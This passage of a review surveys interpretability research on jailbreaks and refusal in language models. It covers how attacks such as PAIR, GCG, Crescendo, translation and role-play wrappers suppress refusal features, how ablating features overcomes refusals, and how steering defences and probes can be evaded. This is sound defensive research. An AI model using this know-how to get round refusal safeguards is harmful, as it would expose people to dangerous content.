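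Swain and Dutta first looked for features whose removal made a model comply with some requests it had refused. In the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, 39 of 50 candidates had this effect. For ten such features in each of three chat models, they used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model complied, then compared the features on the original and rewritten requests. In Gemma 3 4B, six of the ten became weaker and four became stronger. The feature that Swain and Dutta ranked as most likely to be suppressed lost 33% of its strength, while the suppression acting on it rose to 2.3 times its earlier level. In Qwen3 8B, the two highest-ranked features each lost more than half their strength, while the suppression on them more than tripled.

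By contrast, the feature whose ablation overcame the most refusals in Gemma 3 4B became 16% stronger under the jailbreaks. Ablating it turned 82.5% of the tested refusals into compliance. A feature can evidently be necessary for many refusals even if a jailbreak doesn't suppress it, so the features with the largest effect in an ablation experiment don't necessarily explain how jailbreaks work.

Swain and Dutta averaged each feature's strength over the whole prompt, which could exaggerate the falls. A rewrite that adds a story or a pretext is usually longer, so a feature that is equally strong on the same few tokens has a lower average. Length alone wouldn't explain why the suppression rose, though, because that is also based on averages.

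In a further experiment, the researchers strengthened the suppressing features on refused requests without changing the prompts. The target features weakened by up to 42%, and up to 29% of the refusals turned into compliance. Strengthening random active features in the same layers to the same degree weakened the targets by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance. This is good evidence that suppressing the target features in this way can make a model comply.

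It is less clear that this suppression explains actual jailbreaks. When Swain and Dutta weakened the suppressing features on a jailbroken prompt, or restored a target feature to its earlier strength, the model rarely went back to refusing. They conclude that refusal is spread over several features. Chowdhury et al. did bring refusals back, but they restored an average difference across the entire activation, which would include contributions from many features.

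Swain and Dutta illustrate their theory with "story" features that activate on fictional framing and suppress a safety feature. This is the closest anyone has come to a mechanism for jailbreak framing, but their main experiments measure total suppression without identifying what the suppressing features represent. The next step would be to read the passages that most activate the strongest suppressors, then check whether those features also respond to fiction in harmless prompts.

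Swain and Dutta's results also seem to conflict with *HARC*, which found the refusal signal active under PAIR. Both findings can be true because the features in Swain and Dutta's study don't always point along the refusal direction. In Qwen3 8B, the highest-ranked features point away from it, so losing them would not necessarily weaken the signal that *HARC* measured.

### Does a refusal feature keep its meaning in other languages?

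Translation can also work as a jailbreak, since models often refuse less in languages that are rare in their training data. Another forum study aimed to explain this by finding features that interfere with refusal. This plan depended on refusal features having the same meaning in every language, so the study tested that first.

The study used 200 JailbreakBench entries, each in a plain and a jailbreak version. GPT-4o mini translated them into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. The model, which the author identifies as Gemma 2 2B, wrote 30 tokens in reply to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the reply was a refusal. The model refused the plain versions significantly more often in English than in the other languages, but the differences were not significant for the jailbreak versions.

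The author then calculated how each feature's strength related to refusal in each language. For feature 14018, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of refusal in English, but less than half the odds in Japanese. Dozens of features were significantly related to refusal in English, but in the other languages most of these relationships disappeared and some reversed. The author concluded that the meaning of features shifts between languages and abandoned the original explanation.

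Chance could explain much of the general pattern. The dictionary has about 16,000 features, and the study selected those that passed a 5% significance threshold in English. If it didn't correct for testing so many features, many will have passed by chance, and these would lose their relationship with refusal in any new set of prompts, even another English one. Selecting features on half of the English prompts and testing them on the other half would show how much of the loss occurs without a change of language.

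The reversal for feature 14018 in Japanese is harder to attribute to chance, but a commenter on the forum suggested that Japanese refusals may open with a polite preamble, so a 30-token response might end before the model declines. The judge would then count refusals as compliance, and a feature that promoted refusal would appear to reduce it. The author also notes that no human checked the translations.

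Even a real reversal wouldn't prove that the feature's meaning had changed. In the earlier study of Gemma 2B, feature 14018 had a label about controversial statements or actions. A feature could mark controversial requests equally well in both languages while the model refused them in English and answered them in Japanese, in which case only the step from recognising controversy to refusing would differ.

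There is also some doubt about which model the cross-language study tested. Both forum studies report a refusal feature numbered 14018, but dictionaries number their features arbitrarily, so two separate dictionaries are unlikely to have a refusal feature at the same number. The cross-language study places the feature at layer 12 and also describes it as coming from the final layer, but Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. Neuronpedia lists an older dictionary, with 16,384 features, for layer 12 of the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model. If the study used that dictionary, its result does not concern Gemma Scope.

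It is still worth asking whether refusal features in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope do the same job in other languages. A feature's direction is fixed once training ends, but researchers infer its meaning from the prompts they try, and most of the research on refusal features uses English prompts. Correlations in a second language can't settle the question. The direct test would be to ablate a feature on harmful requests in Japanese and see whether refusals fall as they do in English. The author planned ablation experiments like this as a next step.

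## Can steering features make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably?

If jailbreaks work partly by weakening refusal features, a model's operator could try to keep those features strong while the model runs. This easily makes the model refuse more often, but it is hard to do without also making the model refuse harmless requests or get worse at unrelated tasks.

### Raising one refusal feature

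O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether steering features could make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more reliably. They trained their own dictionary of 24,576 features on activations from the sixth layer. They then asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They fixed each of these features in turn at a strength of 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts, some of them elaborately disguised.

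Fixing feature $j$ at strength $c$ changes the activation $\mathbf{x}$ to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

on every token, whatever the prompt is about. The table shows the results for the two most promising features on the full benchmarks, as percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Intervention on Phi-3 Mini | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
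|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Main feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Second feature at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 8.3 |

With the main feature set to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused almost every harmful prompt, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones and solved fewer than half as many math problems as before. With both features set to 12, it scored close to chance on MMLU.

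O'Brien and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the lower test scores. The model had not refused any of the test questions. Passing activations through the dictionary without steering lowered the MMLU score by only about two points and slightly raised the mathematics score. The damage was also not limited to safety features, since raising a feature for philosophy could do even more harm. With that feature raised, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

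The steering strength is a more likely cause. When the researchers multiplied the main feature's natural activation instead of fixing it at a set value, even a factor of 100 only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts and did not change the test scores. A fixed strength of 12 is therefore probably far above what ordinary prompts produce, and it disrupts the model's processing of every token in a mathematics problem.

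Weaker steering has much milder side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, again using their own dictionary, O'Brien et al. raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 60% to 77% by fixing one feature at a strength of 2. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3% to 8%, and scores fell by five points on MMLU and two on GSM8K. At a strength of 3, the model refused 82% of the harmful prompts, but its GSM8K score fell to 7%.

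Whether mild steering is enough depends on the attack. Raising both Phi-3 features to 4 cut the success rate of GCG, the automatic suffix search, from 54% to 13%, with a loss of three points on MMLU and none on GSM8K. But the researchers had generated the suffixes against the unsteered model, so this did not test whether the search could find suffixes that work despite the steering. Steering was much less effective against PAIR, which keeps rewriting a request until it works. PAIR succeeded 91% of the time without steering and 82% with the main feature at 6. The rate fell to 10% only at 12, which badly damaged the model.

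### Restoring what a jailbreak removes

Assogba and colleagues chose features by measuring how a jailbreak changes their strength on a request, and steered many of them at once. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), starts from the paired comparison described in the previous section. Let $d_j^{(i)}$ be the amount by which the wrapper in pair $i$ lowers the average strength of feature $j$ on the request's tokens. The method then has three steps.

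1. Filter: set aside the features that change in nearly every pair, and test whether each remaining feature's differences lean consistently in one direction.
2. Rank: order the features that pass by $R_j = \lvert\mathrm{median}_i\, d_j^{(i)}\rvert \,/\, (\mathrm{std}_i\, d_j^{(i)} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature ranks high if its typical change is large relative to how much the change varies.
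3. Shift: take the top $n$ features and add each one's average difference, $\Delta_j$, to its strength while the model runs. A multiplier $\alpha$ controls how hard to push.

The filter uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. The smallest dictionary in the study has about 65,000 features, so more than 3,000 would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance even if the wrappers affected none of them. Assogba et al. therefore used a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features that pass.

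Because CC-Delta adds the error back and decoding is linear apart from a constant offset, everything except the change cancels out:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\sum_{j\in S}\Delta_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of features CC-Delta selects. In the toy model from the first section, suppose wrappers lower the average value of feature 5 from 5 to 2, and this is the only feature in $S$. With $\alpha = 1$, the sum is $3 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (0,\ 1.8,\ 2.4)$, and the activation $(2.1,\ 2.8,\ 4.3)$ becomes $(2.1,\ 4.6,\ 6.7)$.

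The sum doesn't depend on the prompt, so CC-Delta adds the same vector to every token except special ones such as chat markers. The operator can calculate that vector once and never run the dictionary again. Ordinary steering without a dictionary also adds a fixed vector. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the main method Assogba et al. compared with theirs, uses the whole average difference between activations on plain and jailbroken requests. The comparison therefore tests whether a dictionary helps choose a better vector.

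### Models, dictionaries and attacks

All four dictionaries were ready-made. The table lists them with each chat model's safety score before any defence. The score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as judged by the two automatic evaluators from the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT.

| Chat model | Dictionary | Layer | Safety, fixed attacks | Safety, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
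| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, base model, 65,000 features | 14 | 53.9 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, chat model, 131,000 features | 20 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope, base model, 131,000 features | 17 | 67.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | A separate public release, chat model, 131,000 features | 19 | 53.3 | 17.3 |

The researchers applied twelve fixed attacks to 808 harmful requests, half for training and half for testing. Six attacks were wrappers, and the other six rewrote the request. CC-Delta can only be trained on jailbreaks that contain the request word for word, so they used five of the wrappers for training and kept the sixth wrapper and all the rewriting attacks for an out-of-distribution test. Training requires only prompts, not harmful replies.

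The study measured usefulness as the average of three scores: MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction-following), and a language model's rating of how fluently the steered model replied to harmful requests. It then looked for the safest setting that kept the loss on each score below a chosen limit. The limit matters because a broken model that produces gibberish also scores well on safety, since gibberish can't help anyone do harm.

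### Results against other defences

The fullest comparison for a Gemma model covers Gemma 2 2B on the fixed attacks. "Limit 10" means no measure of usefulness could fall by more than ten points.

| Defence on Gemma 2 2B | Safety | Instruction-following | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 65.7 | 56.8 | 100.0 |
| Self-reminder prompt | 60.1 | 67.7 | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| CC-Delta, limit 10 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 100.0 |
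| CAA, limit 10 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 99.9 |
| CC-Delta, no limit | 99.6 | 25.5 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| CAA, no limit | 99.3 | 25.2 | 22.9 | 6.1 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 | 46.3 | 56.5 | 0.9 |

At the ten-point limit, CC-Delta scores three points higher than CAA on safety. The difference is clearer with no limit, where both methods severely damage the model's fluency, but the model keeps most of its MMLU score under CC-Delta and drops to chance under CAA. This suggests that choosing features avoids some damage to unrelated abilities.

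CC-Delta beat CAA on the unfamiliar attacks on all four models. Its largest lead was on Llama, where CAA badly damaged the model's usefulness on those attacks. These results are the best evidence for CC-Delta, since a real attacker wouldn't use only the five training wrappers. CAA did better on Gemma 2 9B when the attacks were familiar. Across the four models, CC-Delta preserved the individual measures of usefulness better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

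CC-Delta has two settings to adjust, the number of features and the strength, while CAA has only the strength. Picking the safest setting under each limit therefore gives CC-Delta more chances to do well. This can't explain its whole advantage, because variants of CC-Delta with the same two settings did worse in the ablation tests.

The last two defences in the table retrain the model. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely despite the disturbance. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised safety by 37 points and lowered instruction-following by 21, a much better trade-off than CC-Delta's gain of nine and loss of nine. On the 9B Gemma and on Qwen, it was also safer than CC-Delta at settings that kept the model useful, but on Llama CC-Delta matched its safety and preserved more usefulness. The retraining used about twice as much data as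 CC-Delta. Operators can change CC-Delta's strength at any time, but they can't adjust a retrained model's balance between safety and usefulness.

The fluency measure is unfair to circuit breakers, which do very badly in the table. This method trains a model to become incoherent when it starts to produce harmful content, and Assogba et al. rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, where incoherence is the intended result. The fall in instruction-following is a fairer criticism, although MMLU scores barely changed.

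### Why instruction-following suffers

In all four models, instruction-following fell almost linearly as safety rose. MMLU scores held up much better under CC-Delta. A jailbreak wrapper is largely a set of instructions, such as to play a villain or begin the reply with a title, so a vector that makes the model ignore the wrapper may also make it ignore a user's request for three bullet points.

The training pairs can't separate the effect of a jailbreak from the effect of extra instructions, because the wrapped requests always contain both. Researchers could add pairs in which an ordinary request appears alone and inside a long, harmless set of instructions. Features that change as much in these pairs as in the jailbreak pairs probably respond to instructions in general, and leaving them out might reduce the side effects of steering. The remaining features might not be enough to stop a jailbreak,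 however, because the model may follow a jailbreak's instructions using the same mechanisms it uses to follow any others.

### What the dictionary adds

Assogba et al. removed parts of the method on Llama to see which ones mattered. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead of only the request's tokens, Llama lost more usefulness for the same safety. Ranking features by the size of the change, without the statistical test, also worsened this tradeoff. With both parts removed, Llama was nearly useless by the time it became safe.

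They also tried to improve CAA by computing its vector from the matched tokens alone, but safety then plateaued even with stronger steering. The useful part of the change on those tokens seems to be mixed with other changes that a dictionary can filter out but a plain average cannot. However, the experiment covers only one model, the one on which CC-Delta had its largest advantage.

Effective steering usually took tens to hundreds of features. That may help explain earlier poor results, such as those on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark where simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering. Assogba et al. note that earlier studies changed only a handful of features and often relied on automatic labels to choose them. Their own method selects features without using labels, and most of those it found on Llama have labels unrelated to refusal, as the previous section described. The method therefore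 gains control but loses the readability that makes dictionaries attractive. An operator can list the hundred features that make up the vector but can't easily explain why they stop a jailbreak.

Standard measures of a dictionary's quality poorly predicted how well it steers. Assogba et al. compared 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries with different levels of sparsity and found no consistent link between the safety trade-off and either the number of active features or how accurately the dictionary reconstructed the model's activations.

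### Attacks that respond to the defence

Assogba and colleagues tested only the twelve fixed attacks in the original preprint. They added a thirteenth attack, PAIR, in the version for an ICML 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. PAIR was far more effective than the fixed attacks against the undefended models, as the safety scores above show. CC-Delta again gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than CAA on all four models.

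The PAIR test is a useful addition, but it may not test CC-Delta against an attacker who adapts to it. PAIR rewrites each prompt in response to the target model's replies, and Assogba and colleagues don't say whether those replies came from the steered model. If they ran PAIR on the unsteered model and reused the finished prompts, the prompts weren't adapted to the defence. They also didn't test a gradient-based attack such as GCG. CC-Delta only adds a fixed vector, so an attacker who knew the vector could include it in the search.

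Saiyed and Sadiekh (2026) did use such attacks, but against a different defence. They inserted pretrained dictionaries into the residual streams of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models without changing the weights or blocking gradients. The success rates of jailbreaks, including GCG and a similar attack called BEAST, fell by up to a factor of five. Suffixes found on one model also transferred less well to others. The protection changed steadily with the dictionaries' sparsity, and the loss of usefulness depended on the layer.

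If later layers receive only the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation, the protection may come from losing small details that an optimised suffix needs, which would not require any refusal features. CC-Delta and the experiments on Phi-3 Mini avoid this ambiguity by adding the reconstruction error back.

All of this protects only models that someone else hosts. Anyone who downloads Gemma or Llama can run it without the added vector.

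### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, argue that strengthening refusal isn't enough while the model still has a strong tendency to continue with a harmful answer. One part of their method weakens that tendency, and another strengthens refusal.

For the first part, they let the unsteered model begin its reply. They use gradients to find the features that contributed most to those opening words, then set these features to zero throughout a second attempt. The features differ from prompt to prompt. For the second part, they choose one fixed set of features by comparing average strengths on three kinds of text:

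$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{\text{refusal}} - \max\bigl(\mu_j^{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_j^{\text{harmful}}\bigr)$$

The first average comes from refusals, the second from ordinary answers and the third from the unsteered model's answers to harmful prompts. A feature scores well only if it is stronger on refusals than on either of the other two sets, which excludes features for an assistant's general style. The method raises the chosen features only on the first tokens of the reply, which determine whether the model refuses.

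The main experiments used the base versions of Qwen3.5 2B and 4B, with dictionaries that Ding et al. trained for every layer. Ding et al. also wrote a benchmark called GUISE, which contains 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks. For example, one request about laundering money is written as a question about crowdfunding a film. The table gives results for the 4B model as percentages. "Gate" is a version that steers only when the prompt looks harmful. MMLU-Pro is a harder form of MMLU.

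| Method on Qwen3.5 4B | Harmful replies | Clear refusals | Other safe replies | Broken replies | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Random features | 90.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Refusal features, after O'Brien and colleagues | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 | 46.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
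| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

The results look very different when broken replies are counted separately. With the method from the Phi-3 study, harmful replies fell by 25 points, but clear refusals fell too, and almost a fifth of the replies were broken. On a single safety score, this would have looked like progress. Part of the improvement from CorrSteer-A, which chooses features that correlate with refusals the model already produces, also came from broken text.

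When Ding and colleagues tested the two parts of REINS separately, suppressing the harmful answer mostly produced replies that were safe but weren't refusals. Raising the refusal features produced more refusals, but many replies were still harmful. Using both together also worked best on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, where the unsteered model gave harmful replies to about half of the prompts.

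The low refusal rate without steering limits how far these results apply to chat models. A base model has had no refusal training comparable to Phi-3 Mini's, so it may have little refusal behaviour to amplify, which puts the older method at a disadvantage. Ding et al. also revised the GUISE prompts until the same 4B model gave harmful answers to most of them, which helps explain the 90% starting point.

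REINS might backfire on a chat model if the features it suppresses overlap with the harm features that help trigger refusal in Yeo and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because REINS acts only while the model generates its response. At that stage, a fraud feature may help the model continue a fraudulent plan, while on the tokens of the request the same feature could help trigger refusal. Ding et al. name chat models and larger models as the next ones to test.

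### Why random directions are a necessary control

Steering can change how often a model refuses even when the features have nothing to do with refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B with unrelated features or with random directions weakened its refusals, and the model complied with about 4.6% of harmful requests in both cases. A change of this size after steering with chosen features therefore doesn't show that the choice of features mattered.

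The search on Phi-3 Mini provides similar evidence. All 52 candidate features had been active during a refusal, yet 39 of them lowered refusals of harmful prompts below the unsteered rate when each was fixed at a high strength. Many of these drops are small enough to be noise in a sample of 250 prompts, but eight were larger than ten points. The philosophy feature reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 34% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 30%, so it apparently made the model worse at telling the two apart.

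Random features did almost nothing in the REINS experiment, which shows that the method's gains depend on which features it chooses. But the model already answered 90% of the prompts harmfully, so the experiment could hardly have detected weaker refusal. CC-Delta's ablation tests compare ways of choosing relevant features but don't include a random set. A good control would use the same number of random features and scale their combined vector to the length of CC-Delta's, because a shorter vector would have less effect. Researchers should then count refusals and broken replies separately on harmful and harmless prompts.

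### Is steering better than a prompt or a filter?

The simplest alternative to steering is to tell the model to be careful. On Gemma 2 2B, a short reminder to behave responsibly raised safety by six points without hurting instruction-following. CC-Delta raised safety by nine points but lowered instruction-following by nine. However, the reminder is close to the most it can achieve, while CC-Delta can improve safety further.

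On Phi-3 Mini, the system prompt left the test scores nearly unchanged, while the main feature produced far more refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts. But on Crescendo, an attack in which GPT-4o leads the model towards a harmful subject over up to ten turns, the system prompt cut the success rate from 56% to 29%, and the main feature at 12 cut it to 33%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the appendix reports another test with what appears to be the same system prompt and the same scores on the single-turn benchmarks, but a Crescendo success rate of 71%. O'Brien and colleagues say discrepancies like this reflect the difficulty of using a language model as a judge.

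A separate filter is a stronger alternative to steering. Assogba and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text as harmful or not, on the same attacks. Using it to check prompts raised Gemma 2 2B's safety score on the fixed attacks from 53.9 to 82.2, far above the 63.3 that CC-Delta reached at the ten-point limit. Because the filter doesn't alter the model, it can't make the model worse at requests the filter lets through.

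The filter performed much worse against PAIR. Its best score for Gemma 2 2B was 41.8, from checking the replies instead of the prompts, and the other models' scores were similar. CC-Delta could reach considerably higher safety, but only by giving up usefulness. Assogba et al. regard filters and steering as complementary, which seems right for attacks like PAIR. But against the fixed attacks, the filter is the better choice by their own figures for any operator who cares about instruction-following.

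### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

Much of the damage from steering occurs on harmless prompts, which don't need it. O'Brien et al. therefore used the classifier released with WildGuard to decide when to raise the refusal feature. Phi-3 Mini then refused about 86% of harmful prompts, down from 96% with constant steering, because the classifier missed some of them, but most of the damage to the model's usefulness disappeared. The classifier also judged whether the replies were refusals, and it came from the makers of the benchmark, so it may do less well on other prompts.

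The gate in REINS uses the dictionary itself. It averages every feature's strength over the prompt and compares the result with the typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

$$s(\mathbf{t}) = \cos\bigl(\bar{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{t}),\ \mathbf{w}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{t})$ is the list of average feature strengths for prompt $\mathbf{t}$, and $\mathbf{w}$ contains the features with the largest differences, with the rest set to zero. Steering starts only if $s$ passes a threshold, which Ding and colleagues set so that few harmless calibration prompts would trigger steering. REINS without this gate lowered the MMLU-Pro score by almost five points and caused unintended changes in 26.4% of outputs outside its target. Adding the gate returned the score to normal and cut the unintended changes to 0.1%, while safety on GUISE stayed almost the same.

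A gate this accurate makes steering hard to justify. When Ding et al. added the gate, the shares of harmful and refused replies on GUISE changed by at most one percentage point, which suggests that it missed only 1% or 2% of the harmful prompts. If the operator had sent a standard refusal whenever the gate opened, instead of steering, harmful replies would have fallen to around 1% or 2%, compared with 26.7% for the steered model. Steering would still be useful for borderline prompts, where a flat refusal is too blunt and the model might find a safe way to help.

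## Do the features detect harmful requests better than a simpler classifier?

The gate in REINS was already a detector built from features, since it compared a prompt's features with those typical of harmful prompts. The obvious rival is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's raw activations. Both kinds of detector score a prompt with a weighted sum:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{j\in S} w_j f_j + b$$

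The linear probe has a weight for every number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$, while the sparse probe has weights only for a small set $S$ of features. A linear probe needs no dictionary and takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate filter would take about 8 billion. Features are therefore worth using only if they detect harm better than a linear probe or explain more.

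### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes that use features with linear probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe can pick up any pattern that happens to separate its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to do this.

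The probes had to detect harmful intent, so a harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. The team added harmless look-alikes so that spotting keywords would not be enough. These contain the text of a harmful request but ask for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The team kept some jailbreaks and look-alikes out of training.

| | Used in training | Only in the out-of-distribution test |
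|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench, an over-refusal benchmark and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a GCG suffix | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless look-alikes | Count the words in the request, or ignore it in a numbered list | Repeat the request in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |

The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, validated them on 1,014 and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

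The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single-feature probes did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, but it transferred less well to unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat text closed about half of the gap.

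The team describes adding jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so every probe in the comparison could score well partly by detecting the style of a jailbreak. Testing the probes on harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, like those Chowdhury and colleagues used for role play, would show how much this matters.

### Why did the features do worse?

The dictionary loses information, which is part of the answer. Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the dictionary's copy of each activation instead of the activation itself. Its score was only 0.002 lower on new prompts of familiar kinds, but 0.048 lower out of distribution, where it would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe. The limit on the number of features can't explain this drop, because the copy includes the contributions of all the active features. The missing information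 must have been in the error term.

The researchers suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a sparse probe. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely or missed some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns in the data as clearly as the real signal, so that making the probe sparse would not favor the signal. They guess that the cause is a mixture of these.

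There is some independent evidence that a dictionary can miss concepts even when it reconstructs the data fairly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four dictionary designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) blames the encoder. An encoder calculates all the feature strengths in one quick pass, while an older method called sparse coding searches for the best combination of features separately for each activation. In a toy example, sparse coding succeeded on a pair of familiar concepts that had never appeared together in the autoencoder's training data, while the autoencoder failed even though it had been trained with the right answers. A new jailbreak is arguably such a combination.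 But the same theory predicts that linear probes can also fail on new combinations, and DeepMind's linear probe didn't have this problem.

The features did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, before the final comparison. They note that this slightly favours the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same misleading patterns unnoticed.

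### A classifier for refusal

Yeo and colleagues found the opposite using the refusal features they had identified by combining similarity and attribution. They trained one classifier on the strengths of those few features and a linear probe on the raw activations, both using plain harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Half of the test prompts were plain harmful prompts, and half were disguised harmful prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks. The feature classifier was 86% accurate on Gemma and 75% on Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for the linear probe.

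However, the correct label for a successful jailbreak in this test was "harmless". Yeo and colleagues reason that a probe that had learned to detect refusal should classify these prompts as harmless, because the model doesn't refuse them. The test therefore measures whether a classifier can tell that the model will comply. In DeepMind's test, the correct label for the same prompts would have been "harmful".

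The table shows how much depends on this choice. The final column recalculates the average with successful jailbreaks counted as harmful.

| Model | Classifier | Plain prompts called harmful | Jailbreaks called harmless | Average, as published | Average, jailbreaks counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
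| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The recalculated figures reverse the ranking on both models. On Llama, the linear probe did badly in the published test because it labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful, even though that label was correct. The new figures can't show that the probe is a good detector, because every prompt in the test set is a harmful request and a classifier that always answered "harmful" would score 100%.

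The linear probe was also a weak baseline for predicting refusal. Harm and refusal mostly go together on plain prompts, so the probe could not learn from its training data to track refusal rather than harm when the two differed. The other classifier did not have to learn this, because its features had been chosen for their effect on refusal. Those features were also already known to weaken when a jailbreak of this type succeeds.

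A fairer baseline would be a linear probe trained on whether the model refused, with some successful jailbreaks among its examples. An even simpler baseline is the activation's component along the refusal direction, which requires no dictionary. The refusal features came from a shortlist of those closest to that direction, so this component might work just as well. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that refusal features carry information about whether the model will refuse, but not that a dictionary is the best way to get it.

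The difference in labels explains most of the conflict between the two studies, but not the linear probe's poor result on Gemma. That probe classified only 48% of the jailbreaks as harmful, whereas separation was nearly perfect in DeepMind's test. DeepMind's training data included jailbreaks, and most of them added text around or before a harmful request instead of rewording it. DeepMind also used a larger model and scored only how the probe ranked prompts, while Yeo and colleagues counted yes-or-no answers, which depend on the classifier's threshold.

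A classifier that labels successful jailbreaks as harmless would be useless as a filter by itself. It could be useful alongside a detector of harmful intent, because a prompt is probably a jailbreak if the detector classifies it as harmful but the classifier predicts that the model will answer it. On Llama, the two would have disagreed in this way on roughly two-thirds of the successful jailbreaks.

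### Other classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features make good classifiers in general by comparing them with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B.

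They tested whether adding features helps a researcher who already has good methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with five standard methods and once with sparse probes added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score.

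Features also gave no average benefit where Kantamneni and colleagues expected them to help, such as in training sets with as few as two examples or sets where 95% of the examples had the same answer. When some training labels were deliberately flipped, a sparse probe did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, logistic regression usually transferred better.

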